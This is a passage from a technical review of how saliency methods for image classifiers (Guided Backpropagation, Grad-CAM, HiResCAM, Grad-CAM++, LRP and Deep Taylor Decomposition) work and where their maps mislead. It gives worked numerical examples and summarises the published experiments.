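In the trained VGG-16, Nie and colleagues computed maps of the cat for the highest logit and for several randomly chosen ones. The gradient map changed greatly from one logit to another, while the Guided Backpropagation and deconvnet maps stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the average distance between the maps for two random logits was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. The deconvnet's maps changed slightly more than Guided Backpropagation's in the trained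 network.

The gradient's distance was also large in a random VGG-16, where the classes mean nothing. Two unrelated noise patterns are far apart too. So the result is good evidence that Guided Backpropagation ignores the class, but it does not show that the gradient highlights the right pixels for each class.

The same caution applies to a test with an adversarial image, one altered very slightly to fool the network. The alteration made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot and the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed, as we would expect if Guided Backpropagation mostly copies the image. But Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's derivative can vary widely under changes too slight for a person to notice, so some of the change in the gradient map may be due to instability.

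Mahendran and Vedaldi reached a different conclusion about the gradient. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, they replaced the most active output neuron with a random one, and then with a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The maps barely changed under any of the three rules, including the gradient. The two findings may be compatible, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged the maps by eye, while the VGG-16 test measured the distance between them pixel by pixel. Speckle can cover the same object for two classes even when its individual pixels differ.

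They also found that the gradient and Guided Backpropagation are fairly good at picking out foreground objects of any kind. They fed the maps to GrabCut, a program that cuts objects out of photographs, and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines in 4,276 images. On AlexNet, the average overlap (IoU) was 57% for the gradient, 56% for Guided Backpropagation and 48% for the deconvnet, compared with 46% when the same blurred blob was used for every image. Guided Backpropagation's sharper maps gave no better outlines than the gradient's speckle, although GrabCut seems to work better with diffuse maps.

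### Edges that look like scatter or detail

A trained network's Guided Backpropagation map mostly shows edges. Nie and colleagues compared such maps with the output of a trivial edge detector, which subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it. The two looked very similar, except that Guided Backpropagation left out some of the background. Mahendran and Vedaldi offer an analogy with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. If we keep the positions of the waves and randomize their strengths, the edges of the image are still visible. The ReLU masks and pooling switches similarly record where neurons were active but not how strongly.

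If a photograph contains a cat and a dog, the map for "dog" outlines the cat as well and looks scattered. If it contains only a cat, the whiskers and fur look like the details that decided the classification, and nothing in the map shows that it does not depend on the class. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) interpreted the maps in this second way in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, where they wrote that Guided Backpropagation gives the sharpest pictures of the features important for classification. They also compared four networks on two images and noticed that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. If the convolutional layers largely determine the map, the sharper focus may show that better networks filter out more background, but it cannot show which features separate one class from another.

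Edges can still be useful when the features of interest are small and sharply outlined, which may help explain the method's good results on retinal images.

### What Guided Grad-CAM restores

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to restore the class information that Guided Backpropagation loses. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map. Suppose Guided Backpropagation gives 0.8 to both a cat's stripe and a dog's collar. If Grad-CAM for "cat" gives 0.9 at the stripe and 0.1 at the collar, the products are 0.72 and 0.08, so the collar nearly disappears from the combined map.

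Selvaraju and colleagues tested this by showing 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained objects from exactly two categories and asking which category each map showed. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, 53% with the deconvnet and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Backpropagation did not help them identify the class. Guided Grad-CAM did better, but the workers were still wrong almost 40% of the time.

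In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to 2 (clearly VGG-16). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so Guided Backpropagation can help people pick the better network even though its maps hardly depend on the class.

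Guided Grad-CAM's agreement with an occlusion test comes almost entirely from Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the change in the class score with each map's values. The rank correlation was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. All three correlations are low. Because the test covers whole patches, it is also a weak check of whether the fine lines are in the right places.

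Multiplying the two maps cannot make those lines specific to the class. Grad-CAM's coarse map changes only gradually once enlarged, so the contrast between neighbouring pixels comes almost entirely from Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues point to the stripes in their Guided Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" as important for recognizing that kind of cat. The network may well use the stripes, but they would appear in the map even if it didn't, because they are strong edges inside the region Grad-CAM selected.

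Using the guided rule to compute Grad-CAM's weights made the maps less specific to the class, but it reduced the error in locating objects on ImageNet from 59.7% to 59.1%. Most ImageNet images contain only one class, so ignoring the class hardly hurts a method's score on this benchmark.

Guided Grad-CAM also depends on Grad-CAM for its location. If Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of the image, the product shows crisp edges there, which makes the mistake harder to notice than in a blurred map.

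## How Grad-CAM finds a class and why its map can land in the wrong place

Grad-CAM, which supplies the class information in Guided Grad-CAM, usually finds the right object. But its map is coarse, and because Grad-CAM averages gradients, it can give a high score to a location that had no effect on the logit or even lowered it.

### From the logit to the map

Let Aₖ be the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, with Z cells, and let y be the logit for the class. Grad-CAM's weight for that feature map is the average derivative:

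αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i)

The score at cell i is the weighted sum at that cell, after a ReLU:

L(i) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i))

Interpolation between the cell centres then enlarges the grid.

Grad-CAM gets locations from the feature maps and uses the weights to pick out a class. Suppose one feature map responds to cat faces and another to dog faces, and the photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. The maps' activations, written as (left, right), are (5, 0) and (0, 5). If the weights for "cat", which are the average gradients, are 2 and −1, the weighted sum is (10, −5), and the ReLU leaves (10, 0). If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 2, the result is (0, 10). For two breeds of dog, the weights might differ while the high scores stay on the same animal.

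Grad-CAM also avoids most of the speckle in gradient maps. Its backward pass covers only the last few layers, and it gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so an erratic derivative at one cell cannot make that cell stand out from its neighbours.

In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured class sensitivity on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by correlating VGG-16's map for the most likely class with its map for the least likely one. The correlation was close to 1 for Guided Backpropagation and negative for Grad-CAM. They also ran the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest point of the map lies on the object or within 15 pixels of it. With a ResNet50, Grad-CAM hit 90.3% of the time and Guided Backpropagation 82.3%. When the object was small and shared the picture with other classes, Grad-CAM hit 82.3% of the time and Guided Backpropagation 67.9%.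 Always pointing at the centre of the image would score 69.6% on the full set and 42.4% on the harder one.

### What a coarse grid cannot show

The pointing game needs only one correct point, whereas outlining a small lesion takes much finer detail. In a standard ResNet50, the last feature maps are 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A lesion 10 pixels wide fills about a tenth of one cell. If only that cell has a positive score, interpolation turns it into a blob up to 64 pixels wide, with its peak at the centre of the cell. A lesion in the corner of the cell would be centred 11 pixels from the peak both horizontally and vertically. The blob would look the same if the lesion were twice as wide or in the opposite corner.

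A cell can also respond to pixels well outside its own square, because each convolution combines neighbouring cells, so the area of the image that a cell draws on grows from layer to layer. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) cut every connection from the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps of a VGG-16 variant. The five remaining rows lie over the top 80 rows of pixels, but only the bottom 54 rows of pixels could no longer affect the network's output. The remaining cells were therefore responding to parts of the image up to 90 pixels below their own squares. Enlarging the map places each cell's score over its own square, even if the pixels that activated the cell are elsewhere.

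### The averaging error

Suppose a feature map has an activation of 4 at each of two locations, with gradients of 3 and −1. If a single fully connected layer follows, the locations contribute 12 and −4 to the logit. Grad-CAM instead multiplies each activation by the average gradient, which is 1, so it gives both locations a value of 4 even though the second lowered the score. Both pairs of values add up to 8, so checking the total would not reveal the error. If the gradients were 3 and −3, their average would be zero and the feature map would disappear from the result, even though the first location still contributed 12.

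Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a simple fix. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i) = Σₖ (∂y/∂Aₖ(i)) · Aₖ(i)

In the example, this gives (12, −4), which the usual ReLU turns into (12, 0). The formula applies Gradient × Input to a late layer instead of to the pixels.

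HiResCAM's guarantee covers networks in which one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a bias, and the gradient at each cell is its weight, so HiResCAM's products are the terms that the network adds up. The guarantee applies to cells, not to the pixels that activated them. It does not hold for networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or for earlier layers.

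Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map if the network averages each feature map over all its cells before the fully connected layer. Every cell of a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets have this design. Many medical studies use ResNets or DenseNets, so switching to HiResCAM would not change their maps unless the researchers had altered the final layers.

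Where the gradients do vary, Grad-CAM can highlight areas that the network cannot use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a version of this for a small network with random weights and no connections to the lower half of its feature maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the lower half. This is partly because the random sums are as likely to be negative as positive, and the final ReLU removes only the negative ones. The trained VGG-16 variant is stronger evidence, since it had the correct class among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time. They tested it on images with one object in the part the network could use and another of the same class in the part it could not. Grad-CAM and several related methods highlighted much of the unused part. HiResCAM's scores for the disconnected cells would be zero, because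 their gradients are zero.

### What the HiResCAM experiments found

Draelos and Carin compared the methods on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 with the average pooling removed so that the maps could differ. They measured how far each map was from the cells' true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was zero by construction. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, both on the ResNet.

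Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better. Its average IoU was 31.8% on the ResNet and 29.4% on the DenseNet, compared with 29.1% and 28.9% for HiResCAM. Forty-two online workers also gave 3,750 ratings of 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they rated Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's 14%, but for potted plants they rated HiResCAM's as bigger 68% of the time. Draelos and Carin conclude that averaging tends to spread the scores beyond the locations the network used. A network often relies on a small part of an object, so this spreading can make a map more plausible but less faithful.

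The medical experiments used 36,316 chest CT scans. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, trained a network called AxialNet to detect 80 abnormalities. AxialNet scores each slice of a scan with one fully connected layer and averages the scores, and they proved that HiResCAM's guarantee still holds for this design. They then measured what percentage of the highlighted cells fell inside the organs where each abnormality could occur. They had worked out these areas automatically from radiology reports and organ outlines.

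| Training of AxialNet | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormality labels only | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Labels plus a penalty for using the wrong organ | 21.4 | 27.6 |

With ordinary training, the methods performed nearly equally. The gap in the second row is hard to read as a comparison of methods because the penalty was calculated from HiResCAM maps. The gap does show that training changed which locations the network used, and that Grad-CAM's maps mostly did not reflect this change.

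Individual scans show the averaging error more clearly. For three lung findings (groundglass, opacity and aspiration), Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs. Draelos and Carin suggest that these findings activate feature maps that respond to light grey. The heart is a lighter grey than the lung, so it gets the highest score when Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole scan. The two methods gave similar, reasonable maps for honeycombing and two other conditions.

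### Why Grad-CAM needs a late layer

Grad-CAM works poorly at earlier layers, even though they would give a finer grid. Rebuffi and colleagues explain that averaging gives every location the same set of weights, so any difference between a cat and a dog must come from the feature maps. Late feature maps may respond to only one of the animals, but earlier ones respond to edges and textures that both have, so no single set of weights can separate the two. At most layers of a ResNet50, Grad-CAM did worse in the pointing game than always choosing the centre of the image.

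Rebuffi and colleagues also tested the HiResCAM formula under the name "linear approximation". At its best layer, it scored 90.2% on ResNet50 and 86.4% on VGG-16, close to Grad-CAM's 90.3% and 86.6%. This is expected on ResNet50, where average pooling makes the two methods almost identical at the last layer. The methods differed more when the researchers combined maps from several layers of VGG-16. The best combination raised linear approximation to 86.9%, while Grad-CAM fell to 80.6%. Gradients that vary by location can still carry class information in the earlier layers, so a method that keeps them can use the finer grids there.

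### The final ReLU and the rescaling

Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to keep only the regions that support the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects and located the target less accurately. The ReLU also hides evidence against the class. To see it, they reverse the sign of the gradients, which highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident. The ReLU cannot correct the averaging error, because a contribution of −4 may already have become a score of 4 by that point.

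Most software then divides each map by its own largest value, or rescales it from 0 to 1 in a similar way. Maps with peaks of 20 and 0.02 both end up with a peak of 1, shown in the same bright red. The colours therefore can't show whether the evidence was stronger in one image than in another, or for one class than for another.

Selvaraju and colleagues made adversarial changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "tiger cat" fell below one in a quadrillion, but the Grad-CAM map for that class still highlighted the cat. They present this as evidence of robustness, and the feature maps evidently still located the animal. But a reader who saw only the map could be misled into thinking that the network had recognized a cat.

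### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM tends to cover only part of an object, or only some of the objects when several belong to the same class. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) explains this with an example of three 80-cell feature maps, each responding to a different part of the image. The first is active in 15 cells, the second in 4 and the third in 2, and the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, which gives 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part is less than a seventh as bright as the largest. Grad-CAM++ instead uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which is meant to make all three parts equally bright.

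To test Grad-CAM++, they multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the low-scored areas, and measured how much confidence the network lost. On ImageNet, the average loss was 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. They also asked 13 people which map better described the object in each of 250 images. Grad-CAM++ received 110 points and Grad-CAM 56, and the remaining 84 went to "same".

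Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, attribute the improvement instead to ignoring negative gradients. The derivation of the Grad-CAM++ weights has one equation per class and far more unknowns, so it cannot determine the weights. It also treats them as constants, although they depend on the activations. Across 10,000 images, the weights were nearly always close to ½, and rescaling the map removes a constant factor. Lerma and Lucas then ran ordinary Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero. On the darkened images, the network's output was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with the simplified version. When they took gradients of the probabilities instead of the logits, the figures were 1.27 and 1.25.

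If the weights are constant, Grad-CAM++ does not solve the problem it was designed for. All the gradients in the three-part example are zero or positive, so discarding negative ones leaves the small parts as faint as before. Discarding them also makes the averaging error worse. With activations (4, 4) and gradients (3, −1), the gradients become (3, 0), their average is 1.5, and the map becomes (6, 6). *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the many later variants, concludes that none is best in every respect.

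### Networks altered to show any map

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, altered VGG-16 so that Grad-CAM produced whatever picture they chose. In one version, they added a feature map that always contained a smiley face with very large values. They connected it to the next layer with large weights to give it a large average gradient, and adjusted the bias to cancel its constant effect. Grad-CAM then showed the smiley for every image. Accuracy went from 71.592% to 71.594%, a difference they traced to rounding. In another version, Grad-CAM produced normal maps unless the image contained a particular sticker, which the map then highlighted.

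The HiResCAM formula has the same weakness, even in networks that its guarantee covers. Suppose we add a feature map to the two-location example whose values are always (0, 1000), with weights of 1 and a bias of −1000. The logit is still 8, but HiResCAM now gives (12, 996). The network does add up these terms, but the extra 1,000 is the same for every image, and the bias, which has no location, cancels it. A map can therefore correctly show how the network calculates a score without showing what the score depends on.

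Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM is useful for normally trained networks and was not designed to resist tampering. Anyone who inspected the code would also see their changes to the architecture. They worry mainly that Grad-CAM relies on unstated assumptions about the network, which ordinary training might sometimes violate by accident.

### When the scatter comes from the network

A scattered Grad-CAM map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network uses several regions. To tell which, researchers need independent knowledge of what the network relies on. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) used about 45,000 brain scans to train networks to predict measurements specific to one brain region, then confirmed that the predictions failed when they removed that region from the scans. Grad-CAM's maps were often diffuse and missed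 the region, so the maps were wrong. The networks were three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50, a design that normally ends in average pooling, so the coarse grid is a more likely cause than the averaging error.

Erukude, Marella and Veluru (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet50 and a DenseNet121 trained on the same brain scans and chest X-rays. The DenseNet's maps concentrated on tumours and cloudy areas of the lung, while the ResNet's sometimes spread to the skull, heart or ribs. The DenseNet was also more accurate, at 94.3% against 92.5% for tumours and 89.1% against 84.4% for pneumonia. Since the method was the same, the difference probably reflects the networks. But Erukude and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not test whether covering the skull or ribs changed the ResNet's output, which makes the cause harder to establish.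 A map cell over the skull might have been responding to a nearby tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) reports an accurate tumour classifier whose Grad-CAM maps matched the tumours poorly, but cautions that this does not show whether the classifier used other features.

The broader map is sometimes more faithful. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ maps closely followed the fingers, while Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little more. When only the highlighted area remained visible, the network lost 97.4% of its confidence with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026) found a smaller gap for diseased leaves, with losses of 61.6% for Grad-CAM++ and 41.5% for Grad-CAM. This test favours broad maps because they leave more of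 the image visible. But in the sign-language study, Grad-CAM also did better when the researchers removed or restored pixels in order of their scores, which supports the view that the network used the whole hand.

HiResCAM can also highlight the wrong region because the network really is using it. AxialNet, when trained on labels alone, gave an overweight patient a high score for atherosclerosis in the large vessels of the chest, and HiResCAM highlighted the fat in the body wall. A thinner patient with obvious disease in the vessel got a lower score. After the training that penalised reliance on the wrong organs, the map moved towards the vessel and the thinner patient's score rose from 108% to 157% above average. These are only two patients, but the scores changed as we would expect if the network had been using body fat.

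Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make a similar correction. Its maps for a network trained to tell doctors from nurses highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added more images of female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, its accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

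## How LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition divide relevance

HiResCAM stops at a late layer, so its map cannot show which pixels activated each cell. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) continues back to the pixels, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs at every layer. Many rules can divide the relevance, and they differ most when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Some rules then pass on large scores of both signs, which produces speckle. Others limit or drop the negative contributions and produce smoother maps.

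### Conservation and the basic rule

Suppose input i of a neuron has the activation aᵢ and the weight wᵢ. Its contribution is zᵢ = aᵢwᵢ, and all the contributions plus the bias add up to z. If the neuron has relevance R, the basic rule (LRP-0) gives input i

Rᵢ = (zᵢ / z) · R

An input usually feeds several neurons in the layer above. It receives a share of each neuron's relevance, and its relevance is the sum of these shares.

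If a neuron has no bias, the shares of relevance it passes on add up to its own relevance R. If this conservation holds at every neuron, the relevance in each layer adds up to the logit. A bias also contributes to z, so it takes a share of the relevance, and that share never reaches the pixels.

Montavon and colleagues introduced Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) with the added requirement that no score be negative. If the network detects nothing in an image, every score must then be zero, whereas conservation alone would allow positive and negative scores that cancel out. The requirement assumes that nothing in the image counts against the class, which Ancona and colleagues found to be false for the tasks they studied.

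### One neuron under seven rules

Consider a neuron without a bias whose three inputs have activations of 3, 1 and 7 and weights of 1, 2 and −0.7. The contributions are 3, 2 and −4.9, which add up to only 0.1. If the neuron receives a relevance of 1, the common rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30 | 20 | −49 | 1 |
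| ε, with ε = 0.4 | 6 | 4 | −9.8 | 0.2 |
| γ, with γ = 1 | 1.18 | 0.78 | −0.96 | 1 |
| α2β1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| z+ | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| w² | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 1 |
| zB, for inputs from 0 to 10 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 1 |

The basic rule divides every contribution by 0.1, which multiplies it by ten. The resulting shares add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 99.

**The ε rule** moves the denominator away from zero:

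Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε · sign(z)) · R

Here the denominator grows from 0.1 to 0.5, so the shares shrink to a fifth of their size and 0.8 of the relevance disappears. A neuron whose contributions add up to 10 would still pass on 96% of its relevance. The rule therefore mainly reduces the relevance passed on by neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, but it no longer conserves relevance exactly.

**The γ rule** gives extra weight to positive contributions. With zᵢ⁺ for the positive part of a contribution, it is

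Rᵢ = (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / Σₖ(zₖ + γzₖ⁺) · R

With γ = 1, the positive contributions double to 6 and 4, and the denominator becomes 5.1. In an active neuron without a bias, the negative shares add up to at most R/γ in size. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) describe this rule in *Always Keep Your Promises* as a way to remove noise. Setting γ to zero gives the basic rule, and as γ increases without limit, the rule approaches the z+ rule.

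**The αβ rule** divides the positive and negative contributions separately. With zᵢ⁻ for the size of a negative contribution, it is

Rᵢ = (α · zᵢ⁺ / Σₖzₖ⁺ − β · zᵢ⁻ / Σₖzₖ⁻) · R, where α − β = 1

With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs with positive contributions receive 2R in total and those with negative contributions receive −R, however weak the negative contributions are. If the third contribution were −0.1 instead of −4.9, its input would still receive −1, whereas the γ rule would give it only −0.01.

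The αβ rule also fails to conserve relevance if a neuron has no negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron with relevance 12 and contributions of 2, 1 and 1. The usual α2β1 rule passes on 24, because there are no negative contributions to receive the −12. Their corrected version divides the 12 in proportion to the contributions, into 6, 3 and 3.

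**The z+ rule** is the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0:

Rᵢ = zᵢ⁺ / Σₖzₖ⁺ · R

The z+ rule would give the same shares if the third contribution were 0 instead of −4.9. The negative contribution still has an indirect effect, because it lowers the neuron's activation and so usually its relevance. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) points out that using z+ in every layer gives the same map as Excitation Backpropagation, a separate method.

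**The w² and zB rules** are mainly for the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the input values, so the second input receives the most. The zB rule uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, l and h. Its numerator is

zᵢ − lwᵢ⁺ − hwᵢ⁻

where wᵢ⁺ and wᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. For the third input, this is −4.9 + 7 = 2.1. The input receives positive relevance because it could have reduced the neuron's value by 7 but reduced it by only 4.9. Unlike Gradient × Input, this rule can also give relevance to a black pixel with a value of zero.

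### Why the basic rule gives Gradient × Input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives every neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation. This is true of the logit itself, because its relevance is its own value and its derivative with respect to itself is 1.

Suppose it is also true of an active ReLU neuron with activation a and derivative g, so that R = a · g. Since the neuron is active, a equals z. The basic rule gives input i

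(zᵢ / z) · z · g = aᵢ · wᵢ · g

The division by z cancels. Adding the shares from all the active neurons above gives aᵢ times the sum of their wᵢ · g terms, and by the chain rule this sum is the derivative with respect to aᵢ. Inactive neurons pass down neither relevance nor the derivative. A max-pooling unit passes all of both to the largest value in its block. The same relation therefore holds in every layer, and each pixel's relevance is its value times the derivative with respect to it.

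Ancona and colleagues proved this equivalence for the ε rule when ε is negligible. It also holds for networks with biases if the rule assigns each bias its share of the relevance, although the pixel scores then no longer add up to the logit.

The equivalence also explains why the score of −49 is so large. A relevance of 1 at an activation of 0.1 requires a derivative of 10. If the derivative were 1, the neuron's relevance would be 0.1, and the shares would be 3, 2 and −4.9. As z approaches zero, the relevance shrinks as fast as 1/z grows, so the shares stay finite.

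Sigmoid and softplus activations lack this safeguard. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is close to zero, so for an input of 0.01, the output is about 50 times the input. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε rule gave no meaningful maps in networks with sigmoid or softplus activations. They suspect the high ratio of output to input is the cause, because it concentrates the scores on a few features.

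### How near-cancellation produces speckle

Even in a ReLU network, the shares can be much larger than the relevance they divide. With a derivative of 1, the example neuron divides a relevance of 0.1 into shares whose absolute values add up to 9.9. A convolutional neuron takes its inputs from a small patch, so neighbouring positions can receive large scores of opposite sign.

These shares can also vanish suddenly. If the third contribution changed from −4.9 to −5.01, the neuron would switch off and all three shares would drop to zero. Gibaru and Nyiri proved that the size of such a jump depends on the contributions that cancel, not on the size of the input change. Under the z+ rule, a relevance of 0.1 gives shares of only 0.06 and 0.04, which shrink smoothly to zero as the neuron switches off. With any rule, the map may still jump if a different value becomes the largest in a max-pooling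 block.

The z+ rule also prevents scores from growing as they pass through the network, because a neuron's shares are all positive and add up to R. Under α2β1, the absolute values of the shares can add up to 3R, so their total could triple at each layer. Over VGG-16's 16 layers of weights, this allows growth by a factor of 43 million, although cancellation keeps the actual growth far smaller. In their 2017 review, Montavon and colleagues report that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, while z+ was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet, which is consistent with the limit on growth rising with depth.

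Gibaru and Nyiri compared the rules on VGG-16, using their corrected version of α2β1. They measured how much of the logit went to the biases, how much of the pixel relevance was negative, and how much of the absolute pixel relevance fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. They also added very faint noise to 40 photographs and measured how much the maps changed.

| Rule | Logit left in biases | Negative share of pixel relevance | Relevance on the animal | Median change under noise |
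|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92% | 50% | 74% | 1.5% |
| α2β1 | 32% | 20% | 86% | 0.073% |
| z+ | 16% | 0% | 82% | 0.06% |

The animals covered about 58% of the image on average. The basic rule scored above this baseline, but half its relevance was negative. Its positive and negative pixel scores largely cancelled, leaving 92% of the logit assigned to the biases. Total relevance matched the logit almost exactly when the biases were included, but the pixel scores alone accounted for very little of it. The noise switched only 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off, but it also changed which value was largest in 2,785 max-pooling blocks. The result is therefore consistent with the theory of jumps but does not isolate the effect of the ReLUs.

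The z+ rule works well here partly because VGG-16's hidden activations are never negative. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, has both positive and negative hidden values. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the usual z+ rule lost a median of 45% of the logit. The loss occurred where the network adds two negative values, which leaves no positive contribution to receive the relevance. Under α2β1, the absolute scores added up to a median of 21 times the logit.

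### How Deep Taylor Decomposition derives the rules

Researchers had originally chosen LRP's parameters by trial and error. DTD was meant to derive them from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point using its value and slope there. Montavon and colleagues first considered applying this to the whole classifier f. They choose a root point x̃, an image similar to x for which f(x̃) = 0. The first-order expansion is then

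f(x) ≈ Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

and each term is the relevance of one pixel. For a building detector, a good root point might be the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference between the two images would then contain only the building.

Finding a root of a deep network requires a slow search that may fail. The nearest root may also be an adversarial image that looks the same as the original, which would make the difference between them meaningless. DTD avoids this search by expanding each neuron separately, because a single neuron is simple enough that a formula can give its root.

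The derivation begins with a network whose logit is the sum of one ReLU layer's outputs. These outputs cannot be negative, so the logit is zero only if they are all zero. Expanding the logit around that point gives each neuron a relevance equal to its output.

The next step expands the neuron's output in terms of its inputs. A root point must lie on the boundary where the neuron switches off. To find one, we start at the actual input and move in a straight line along some direction v until we reach the boundary. The expansion then gives

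Rᵢ = vᵢwᵢ / Σₖ(vₖwₖ) · R

The choice of v determines the rule:

- If the inputs can take any value, the shortest route to the boundary is along the weights, so v = w. This gives the w² rule.
- If the inputs cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, DTD moves the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged. This gives the z+ rule.
- If the inputs are pixels with a limited range, DTD moves those with positive weights towards the lowest value and those with negative weights towards the highest. This gives the zB rule.

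In the one-neuron example, the z+ root is (2.94, 0.98, 7). The first two inputs differ from the root by 0.06 and 0.02, and the third is the same, so the terms of the expansion are 1 × 0.06, 2 × 0.02 and 0. They add up to the neuron's output of 0.1. Scaling them to add up to a relevance of 1 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, as in the table.

In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues write this relevance as the neuron's output times a factor that summarises those layers. If the layer above uses the z+ rule, this factor changes only slightly with the neuron's output, so they treat it as a constant. The constant cancels out of the formula, so the same rules apply at every depth. DTD therefore uses z+ in every layer except the first, which can use w² or zB.

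The derivation also requires zero or negative biases. Real networks have positive biases too, and Montavon and colleagues treat these as extra inputs that absorb some relevance.

"Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition" tests the constant-factor approximation on a digit detector with two hidden layers. For comparison, a separate model was trained to predict the relevance of first-layer neurons, and its predictions were used in the expansion. Its maps looked about as good as those from the approximation, while the squared gradient and the whole-network expansion gave noisy, incomplete maps. On photographs, DTD maps for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet covered whole objects, although much of the relevance went to the background when sheep stood in front of one of a similar colour. The photograph maps were judged by eye, so they are better evidence of focus than of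 faithfulness.

### Objections to the root points

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this derivation does not justify the maps. A ReLU network is made up of linear regions, each with a constant gradient. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point is in the same region as the input, because the gradient may be completely different elsewhere. They prove that expanding one layer at a time does not enlarge the permitted region, and the DTD formulas do not ensure that the root points stay inside it.

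They tested this on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. None of the four rules they tested always gave matching gradients. With the γ rule, the gradients matched only 38.7% of the time. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the original input, so moving to that point could not explain the output. A test on one small untrained network can disprove a general guarantee, but it does not show how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

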